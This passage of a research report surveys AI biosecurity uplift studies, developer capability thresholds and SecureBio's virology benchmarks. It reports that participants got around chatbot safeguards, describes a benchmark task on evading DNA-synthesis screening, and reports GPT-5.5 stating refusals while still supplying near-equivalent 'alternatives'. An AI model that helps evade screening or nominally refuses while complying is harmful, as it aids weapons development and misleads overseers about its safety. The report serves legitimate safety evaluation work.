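A larger study appeared within days of RAND's newsletter. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

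Gryphon, the consultancy that had warned about chatbots, helped design and carry out both of the early studies that found little or no uplift. For this study, its specialists wrote the five research tasks, one for each broad stage of creating a biological threat, and designed the marking scheme. A Gryphon virologist marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second outside expert confirmed the marks. Gryphon also trained the participants and ran the ethics review, and Casagrande co-wrote the paper.

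The tasks used different biological agents, so combining the answers would not give anyone instructions for a single weapon. Participants worked alone in proctored sessions of up to five hours, and most finished in about three. Among those given GPT-4, the experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, which measured whether answers contained the practical details needed for each step, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The model did not make either group faster or more inventive. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

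For two reasons, the study does not show whether the experts gained more than the students because of their expertise or because they had a better model. The experts used a version that did not refuse, while the students used the ordinary model and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

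OpenAI suggested that its conclusion may have differed from RAND's because its study used the unrestricted model, a larger sample, a different marking scheme, and individuals on short tasks instead of teams on long ones. RAND's experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest improvement like the one OpenAI observed, so the two results do not really conflict.

OpenAI's staff were also surprised by how much the control group could find. Step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice were "just a quick internet search away", yet bioterrorism has been rare. OpenAI took this to mean that the main obstacles were more likely to be laboratory access and practical expertise, which neither study tested.

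### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons soon drew criticism. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, for a total of 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, the difference needed for significance on a single task would then rise from about 0.47 standard deviations to about 0.92.

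Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction was the wrong choice because it suits researchers searching through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, while OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

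Marcus is right about the main question. A correction that reduces false alarms is an odd choice for a study meant to give early warning, and OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. But some of his other evidence is weaker than he suggests. He noted that experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 more often on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. The same people did all five tasks, though, so the results are not independent.

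Marcus also highlighted a task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance alone would split the five successes at least this heavily in favour of its users about 17% of the time. Marcus wanted more experts and a single test that the researchers had registered in advance, which would have avoided the argument about corrections.

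In March 2024, Matthew Walsh (2024) criticised both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, mainly because their conclusions might be too broad. RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested access to information, so neither had tested whether anyone could create or use a weapon. He also thought the scores hid useful information. Two of RAND's plans could get the same low mark for quite different reasons, and knowing those reasons might help prevent attacks. OpenAI's marking scheme gave no credit for correct later steps if someone had missed an early one.

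Walsh questioned how far the results would generalise, because RAND had not named its chatbots and OpenAI, he wrote, had used only one threat scenario. OpenAI's five tasks each involved a different process and agent, so his second point is not quite right. But five is still a small number, and OpenAI kept the tasks secret, so outsiders cannot judge how representative they were.

Walsh also raised a problem with funding. If AI companies pay for their own studies, people will suspect a conflict of interest, but independent researchers may not get access to unreleased or modified models like the one OpenAI gave its experts. RAND's teams, for example, lacked such access and used chatbots with their refusals in place.

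Neither RAND nor OpenAI seems to have replied to Walsh in public, but both had already conceded several of his points. RAND had proposed in its report to divide the scores into finer categories and test more models, and OpenAI had written in its paper that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Neither resolved how much uplift should worry anyone. OpenAI said it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and a larger sample would not have answered that.

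### What developers kept, and what has changed since 2023

Developers went on comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Anthropic's March 2024 test used the same kind of baseline, Google alone. Anthropic later ran longer trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the notable uplift in those trials contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It is unclear how much of this developers learned from RAND, because Anthropic already wanted such a comparison in July 2023.

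The studies' weaknesses also persisted. Zhang and colleagues describe the samples in earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants, for example. Trials of that size have trouble detecting modest effects, as RAND's did, so a result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence for a developer that needs to rule out danger.

The 2023 results are weak evidence about current models. Mouton and colleagues limited their conclusion to models available in summer 2023 and said they had not measured how far those models were from being useful. OpenAI tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run data analysis.

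By 2025, the results on written biology tasks were very different. Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices access to several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the RAND study, refusals had frustrated most of the LLM A teams.

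The study's tasks were test questions and computer-based problems, so it did not repeat RAND's experiment with newer models. Such tasks are easier to mark than an attack plan and may be easier for a model to help with. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between working with and without the models, while another 47 did the coding tasks. Still, even the bottom of the confidence interval is a large effect, and developers have since built better models.

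The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Casagrande had suspected something similar of RAND's researchers in 2023. If users become more skilled with chatbots, uplift could grow even without a better model.

Newer systems can also do more than answer questions. In June 2026 Lee and colleagues, including Ella Guest from RAND's 2024 study, reported that AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs. RAND's published views have also changed. In December 2025 Brent and McKelvey argued that current models increase the risk of biological weapons.

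The internet-only baseline has become harder to maintain. In its 2024 study, OpenAI warned the control group that using any generative AI, including AI features in search engines, would disqualify them. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to use a search tab without Google's AI summaries. People who search the web now get AI-written answers without asking for them, so the uplift measured in these trials includes help that anyone can already get from a search page.

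## Novices and experts in the developers' risk thresholds

A developer can act on an uplift study only if it has decided how much help, and to whom, would be too much. Developers record that decision in their safety frameworks as capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Companies word their thresholds differently, so a model that helps virologists but not beginners may cross one company's threshold and not another's.

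In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described the published biological thresholds as typically slight variations on one test, whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. That description fits less well now because some companies no longer define the attacker by expertise, and Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for skilled attackers twice in 2026.

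### How the thresholds compare

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two biological thresholds, called High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has one threshold for known weapons (CB-1) and one for novel weapons (CB-2). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a "critical" level and, since April, a lower "tracked" level. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists help with weapons as one of the capabilities Microsoft tracks.

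Meta and xAI have replaced the texts compared here. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* is included because its test is unusual. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, keeps chemical and biological risk as one of three areas of concern. The xAI entry is the description of the danger in the company's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Its replacement, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), was published in June 2026 and organises testing around the model's behaviour: how open it is to abuse, whether it has tendencies such as deceiving users, and what dual-use abilities it has.

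| Threshold | Actor | Help from the model | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model with no human involved | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering work on a regulated or new one | Possibly millions of deaths |
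| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Stands in for one of the world's few leading specialists, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
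| Google DeepMind, critical | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in reference scenarios, compared with having no generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in reference scenarios, on the same comparison | Significant but not severe |
| Meta, version 1.1 | State and non-state actors, with high or low skill | "Uniquely" enables an attack scenario | Catastrophic |
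| xAI, August 2025 | "Bad actors" | Lowers the barrier to developing weapons | Serious injury to people, property or national security |
| Microsoft | An "actor" seeking such weapons | Significant capability uplift | A threat to national security or to public safety at scale |

A model that enabled a biology graduate to make a known agent capable of killing thousands of people would meet OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1. It would probably also meet Google DeepMind's critical level, since few graduates have large resources.

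A virologist with a doctorate and little money might want the same known agent and get advice from the model that is useful only to someone with that training. OpenAI's High threshold covers novices, and its Critical threshold covers experts only when the threat is new, so the model meets neither. Anthropic's two thresholds leave the same gap. Google DeepMind's wording covers the virologist because it classifies attackers by resources and not by training. However, it excludes a well-funded state programme, which is not "low to medium resourced". Google DeepMind's framework also does not describe its reference scenarios, so outsiders cannot check which attackers they involve.

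The companies also disagree about what to compare the model's help with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With fixed baselines like these, a company must count help that users could also get from a competitor's chatbot. By contrast, Meta's word "uniquely", read literally, means that once one company releases a model that enables an attack, no later model of similar ability can cross the threshold. Google DeepMind may take competitors into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but not when it decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

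Even within one company, the definition of harm can vary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, has three tiers, and the second and third repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording almost exactly. But the risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

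The developers' responses also depend on which threshold a model reaches. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had determined which safeguards would be enough. Google DeepMind requires a formal safety argument at its critical level and a lighter assessment at its tracked level. An executive quoted in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) said no model had yet reached the critical level.

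Anthropic's thresholds used to be more binding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if competitors do not.

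### Anthropic's changing test for skilled attackers

Anthropic introduced capability thresholds in October 2024. The novice threshold appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). It covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic reasoned that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to cause damage with these weapons, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

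On March 31, 2025, Anthropic added CBRN-4, a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. A model could qualify by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or dramatically lowering technical barriers. It therefore covered a model that was useless to beginners but could save a state laboratory years of work, even on an existing weapon. It did not cover trained people outside government, such as a private group of virologists, who also had too much expertise to fall under CBRN-3.

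Version 3.0, in February 2026, closed that gap but created others. It set separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The novel-weapons threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. It therefore covered the private group of virologists if they were working on a novel weapon. The wording quoted here comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which made mostly clarifying changes unrelated to biology.

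The weapon also had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model that helped an expert team create a new pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19 would therefore meet neither threshold, because the novice threshold did not cover expert teams and the other required greater harm. CBRN-4 had covered faster work by a state programme on a known weapon, but the new thresholds did not. They also no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons. For novices, Anthropic added the condition that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage, which excludes weapons likely to harm only a few people.

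Around the same time, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the threat from novel weapons as "inherently uncertain". Three months later, in version 3.3 (May 26, 2026), the company rewrote the test. To meet it, a model must now "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to novel weapons. With the model's help, a well-resourced team must be able to do all the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example).

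In a hypothetical case, a team with several million dollars and a few recent PhDs uses a model to develop a new agent far more harmful than COVID-19. The model finds relevant research, corrects the team's experimental designs and cuts the expected time from six years to two. But its advice isn't good enough at one stage, so the team still has to recruit one of the few hundred people in the world who know how to proceed. The model would meet the threshold under the April wording, because saving four years is significant help, but not under the May wording, because the team still needs the specialist.

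The May revision also lowered the harm threshold, from "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable to or worse than" it. A model that fully replaced the specialist for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 would therefore meet the new wording but not the old. Because the revision raised the required model capability while lowering the required harm, it did not simply loosen or tighten the standard.

The change log gives only one reason for the revision, "to better track the threat model of concern". The change seems reasonable, because any good research assistant gives scientists significant help, so the old test could eventually have covered ordinary scientific software. The new test is whether the model removes a specific barrier, and its footnotes describe the team Anthropic has in mind in much more detail.

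A large acceleration that stops short of fully replacing specialists no longer counts, even though a programme that finishes in two years instead of six is more dangerous. The test also depends on Anthropic being right that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If a project is more likely to fail for lack of time or money, a model could make success much more likely without replacing any specialist. An intermediate level like Google DeepMind's tracked level would cover such a model.

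The difference affects what protections a model gets. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers, to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past, probably including security against theft at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. A model that narrowly misses CB-2 would not trigger any of these measures.

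### Revisions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind at first distinguished between novices and experts but later dropped the distinction. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had two biological levels: "Bio amateur enablement" covered help that lets non-experts develop known threats, and "Bio expert enablement" covered help that lets people with a PhD or more develop novel ones. The company explained the expert level by saying that very few agents can cause exceptional harm, so discovering new or enhanced ones could make a very severe attack or accident more likely.

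Neither of the 2024 levels remains in the current framework. Its resource-based wording covers a highly trained attacker with few resources and a known agent, whom the 2024 levels did not cover, but excludes an expert in a well-funded programme, whom they did. The tracked level added in April 2026 covers smaller attacks.

OpenAI dropped the risk level that covered help for experts with known threats. Its first framework, a beta version from December 2023, had four levels. Medium covered giving existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. High covered giving the same kind of help to anyone with basic training, or enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Critical included highly dangerous new threats. Version 2 of the framework has no Medium level, and experts appear only under Critical. In OpenAI's document for regulators, the lowest tier covers "minor uplift"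 to experts, and the tier above it covers novices. Substantial help for experts with known threats has no clear place in either document.

That may matter because, in September 2024, OpenAI released a model that it said helped experts with known threats but did not help novices.

### The dispute over o1-preview

OpenAI reported that o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated its risk Medium. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model that remained at Medium after safeguards, but not one that remained at High. OpenAI thought the risk was limited because these experts already knew a great deal. It also concluded that the model did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace.

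That November, Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disputed the second conclusion in an essay titled *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. Righetti argued that OpenAI's published tests did not clearly show that o1-preview was safe in the hands of novices, though he did not claim that it was dangerous. On a multiple-choice test about faults in laboratory protocols, the model scored at least as well as human experts. It also did well on a troubleshooting test developed with Gryphon Scientific, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. Experts did better than the model on DNA cloning problems, but they had software tools that it lacked.

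Righetti was right that a low score on such tests can rule out expert-level help, while a high score leaves the question open, as in McCaslin and colleagues' multiple-choice example. Because o1-preview scored high, OpenAI could rely only on its argument about hands-on skill, which was plausible but had not been examined in any of these tests.

Tests in which experts use the model have a related problem. Suppose a task requires ten pieces of knowledge. An expert who already has nine gets the tenth from the model and can now finish the task. A beginner who starts with two gets six more, a much larger gain, but still fails. The expert's result doesn't predict the beginner's, because the expert's small gain would suggest that the model adds little, while the expert's success would suggest that it adds enough to be dangerous.

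Experts can also catch errors in a model's answers that would mislead a novice, but they may dismiss as obvious an explanation that a novice needs. Finding out what novices can do with a model therefore requires a study of novices, or at least a test so easy that a model that fails it could not usefully help them.

That December, in its report on the finished o1 model, OpenAI added open-ended troubleshooting questions and compared the model's answers with those of PhD scientists with laboratory experience. These tests were harder to pass by guessing and gave a better basis for ruling out expert-level advice, but they did not measure what beginners could achieve with the model.

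OpenAI has since changed how it treats inconclusive evidence. It states in its document for regulators that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that approach, Righetti's objection would count in favour of stronger safeguards. In September 2024, OpenAI had resolved a similar uncertainty by relying on an untested argument.

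### How far outside experts shaped the wording

Public evidence that specialists influenced these thresholds varies in strength. Influence is *documented* when a public text connects identifiable outside work to the threshold. It is *stated* when the company reports consulting experts but gives no names or details. It is *inferred* when the only evidence is that the threshold resembles outside work, or that the company has a known relationship with a specialist.

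The one documented case is in xAI's *Risk Management Framework Draft* (2025). xAI proposed to measure risk partly with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work. It gave 15% as an example of a threshold, alongside expert virologists' average score of 22.1%. So outside specialists had supplied both the test and the human score, but xAI said it would choose its tests and thresholds later.

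Most other companies acknowledge experts in general terms. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its choice of which capabilities to prioritise drew on commissioned research reports, discussions with domain experts and input from expert forecasters. Google DeepMind (2025) said when it announced the second version of its framework that it had worked with experts in industry, academia and government to understand the risks better. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* gives slightly more detail. It lists published literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement as the basis for its attack scenarios, and describes the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain.

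| Threshold | Grade | Evidence | Are biosecurity experts named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Stated | Threat models draw on "external experts" | No |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 (2025) | Stated | Commissioned reports, domain experts and forecasters | No |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | Inferred | Closely follows CBRN-3; Gryphon had earlier tested Anthropic's models | No |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (February and May 2026 wording) | Inferred | Earlier consultation may have carried over | No |
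| Google DeepMind, amateur and expert levels (2024) | Inferred | Resembles Sandbrink's 2023 argument about wider access and a higher ceiling of harm | Not in the main text |
| Google DeepMind, critical and tracked levels (2026) | Stated | Collaboration with experts, and expert surveys | No |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Stated | Threat modelling with outside experts where needed | No |
| xAI, draft of February 2025 | Documented | Virology test and experts' average score | The test is named |
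| Microsoft, weapons capability | Stated | Advice from internal and external experts | No |

These grades describe the public record, and the real influence may have been greater, since companies have reasons to keep advisers' names private. Anthropic, for example, redacts sensitive details about organisations it works with from its published risk reports. The statements are also vague about what the experts influenced. Anthropic's 2025 statement is about the decision to prioritise certain capabilities, so it doesn't show that an adviser suggested the phrase "moderately resourced state programs" or chose an undergraduate degree as the mark of a novice.

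Gryphon's red teaming, which covered both novices and trained scientists, very probably shaped how Anthropic thought about attackers. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, after the red teaming, and added the separate threshold for expert teams a year and a half later. But no public document shows that the wording of either threshold came from Gryphon.

Confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation, because the same companies name other sources. Anthropic and OpenAI both credit METR with the idea of a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Google DeepMind cites RAND's report on protecting model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) as the basis for its security levels. The public record therefore shows more clearly who influenced the frameworks'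 structure and security rules than who influenced their biological content.

OpenAI's Critical threshold compares a new threat to a "Class A" agent on a list from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The comparison documents OpenAI's use of an outside classification, but it is not evidence that anyone at the agency advised the company.

The companies' own leaders decide on the wording, whatever advice they take. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also plans to have outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company assess its risk reports. It wants those reviewers to have experience testing AI systems for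 dangerous capabilities but does not require them to know biology.

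## Virology tests built by practising scientists

The 22.1% expert score in xAI's draft framework came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark that SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions or tasks so that people can compare them. Many earlier biology benchmarks tested facts that a student could look up. SecureBio wanted to measure how well a model could give the kind of help a virologist gets from an experienced colleague when an experiment fails.

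### How virologists wrote the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists who had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. It contacted some by email and met others at a virology conference, according to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. In all, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question presents an experimental problem and a choice of explanations or next steps.

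Other experts reviewed and edited every question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew each other's identities. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

The test covers dual-use virology methods, which can serve both beneficial research and misuse. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are all standard and used by researchers every day, and SecureBio says the test does not measure hazardousness as such. It argues that a model able to troubleshoot ordinary methods can troubleshoot worrying ones equally well.

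SecureBio recommends a format in which the model is given a list of statements and must select all the correct ones and none of the others, with no partial credit. On a question with five statements, someone who guesses on each has about a 3% chance of getting the question right, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, gets 0.74^5, or about 22%, of the questions right. At 85% per statement the score is 44%, and at 91% it is 62%. A person who knows the subject fairly well can therefore score 22%, and a moderate improvement in knowledge can double that score.

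### Comparing each expert with the models

An expert on one family of virology methods may know little about another, so SecureBio gave each expert only questions in areas they had named as strengths. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the results, adds that nobody answered a question they had written or reviewed. The experts could use the internet.

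The experts averaged 22.1% on the questions they answered. OpenAI's o3, the best model in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test, which included fields that any given expert would not know. To make the comparison fairer, SecureBio calculated o3's score on just the questions each expert had answered. By that measure, o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

SecureBio also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro already outscored the median expert when Google released it in February 2024. The public therefore had access to such a model for 14 months before anyone published the result.

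Scores have kept rising. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio reports later figures in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2.

| Model | Result published | VCT score | Share of experts it beat |
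|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | About 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | About 61% | Not stated; far above the median |

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revised version that SecureBio designed to be harder to answer using shortcuts, such as clues in the wording. The matching scores suggest that shortcuts explain little of the model's performance, although the new version could be easier in other ways.

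The experts' low average is harder to interpret. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while models are good at it because they learned from a whole field's writing. If so, a lone virologist is a weak comparison for a model, since working scientists ask each other for help. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio to measure how experts do on the test as a group.

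The answer key can also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which the models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

Another objection is that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already be an expert. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same chatbots can take a beginner to the point where an experiment fails, and that the test covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without guidance. Test results can't show who is right, because no beginner does laboratory work in the test. Novices have since answered VCT questions with AI help, but that was also a written exercise.

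### Choosing questions means choosing a threat model

The VCT measures competence across virology. SecureBio's later tests are narrower, and each depends on a judgement about which attacker or ability matters.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with four groups of human viruses that a panel of experts picked as especially concerning for misuse. If the panel overlooked a group, a model could become very good at working with it and its score would not change. For the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), a panel chose methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The MBCT therefore measures general bench competence more directly, which a virologist would have but a beginner would lack.

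The 96 questions in World Class Biology (WCB) require knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, and graders mark free-form answers against lists of points that must and must not appear. Ben Mueller says the test is meant to detect when a model can stand in for a scientist with rare expertise, in a note within *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe's post on leadership changes at SecureBio. Experts score under 15%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. WCB's purpose is close to that of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, but CB-2 describes work from design to deployment, which is far more than a written answer covers.

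GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the HPCT and 52.0% on the VCT, probably because the HPCT's questions are easier. Experts also do better on the HPCT, at about 31%, and GPT-5.5's lead relative to the experts' scores was slightly smaller there. Its higher HPCT score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it knows the most worrying viruses best.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. SecureBio reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which count only the questions a model answered. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the HPCT by this measure but refused more than 90% of the questions. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions and those are the hardest, its corrected score will overstate how well it would do on the full test.

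Newer tests evaluate agents, AI systems that use software to carry out multi-step tasks. These tests combine the two technologies Sandbrink distinguished in 2023, language models and biological design tools. SecureBio's ABLE consists of nine tasks in a protein-design workflow, from planning the work to choosing among finished designs, and requires the agent to operate specialised biological AI models. Another test, ReproBAIT, requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper about it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

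ABC-Bench covers three steps in assembling viral DNA, including an attempt to get past DNA suppliers' screening and the programming of a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains that its designers chose steps that are difficult, easy to score objectively and informative about part of the route to an attack. Every model tested beat the median PhD biologist on every task. The models' lead partly reflects coding skill, since all three tasks involved programming, where the biologists were weakest. SecureBio considers the screening task more relevant to security because it has no published method to follow. The models did worse on that task, and the biologists were most competitive on it.

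With agents, it can also be hard to say what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run of ABLE's planning task, but it often went on to describe an "alternative" that met many of the original request's criteria. A developer that counted only the stated refusals would have overestimated the model's safety.

SecureBio measures refusals directly with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by specialists with PhD-level expertise. The specialists use their judgment of which knowledge is dangerous to sort the prompts into topics that developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers only, and topics open to everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Because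 results may not last, SecureBio now repeats the test after release.

One of these tests led OpenAI to change a model. In October 2026 SecureBio gave an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra a harder version of the DNA screening task, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection in case someone got around the filters.

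### Starting from the attacker's tasks

SecureBio began with what virologists know and then narrowed its focus, whereas a group at two consultancies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, began with the attack. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue that existing benchmarks treat questions in isolation, ignore differences between attackers and leave out the non-biological parts of an attack. They also say that most benchmarks avoid the agents traditionally associated with weapons programmes and check whether an answer is right rather than whether the model outperforms a search engine.

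The VCT is open to most of these criticisms, though SecureBio partly addressed the one about search engines by removing questions that non-experts could answer online. The point about traditional agents also challenges SecureBio's assumption that skill with ordinary methods carries over to dangerous ones. Ackerman and colleagues note that the public record on a weapons agent can differ greatly from the record on a common laboratory microbe, with less about handling and more about history. A test with harmless substitutes might therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's knowledge of weapons agents.

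The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark divides a bacterial attack into categories, elements and tasks, with questions written for each task. It includes only prompts that traditional search tools do not answer well, 1,010 in all. Because each prompt is tied to a specific task, an AI developer can see where in an attack a model would help most and strengthen its safeguards there.

The prompts have no answer key, which reduces the information hazard but means that people must judge every response. In a pilot with one openly available model, 15 experts reviewed 942 responses. Some of the experts were microbiologists, and others specialised in biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states. They rated each response for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 responses, so a typical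 response received three to six sets of ratings. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name because the model so rarely refused to answer.

This is closer to a full threat model than anything SecureBio has published, and it suits a developer deciding where to put safeguards. But it is slow, and a company that releases a model every few weeks cannot easily collect thousands of expert ratings each time. The ratings are also opinions about danger, so they may change with different experts.

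RAND looked for a way to reduce that labour. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer knowledge questions and write instructions for common laboratory techniques, then used an automated grader to score the instructions against expert rubrics. In preliminary checks, the grader did about as well as human experts, but Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study before anyone relies on it. They also had trouble writing rubrics that handled the order of steps, a problem similar to one Walsh had criticised in OpenAI's 2024 marking scheme.

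Scores also rose with the models' general reasoning ability. Developers can therefore expect a model with stronger general reasoning to do better on biology tests, even if nobody trained it for biology.

### How the tests entered system cards

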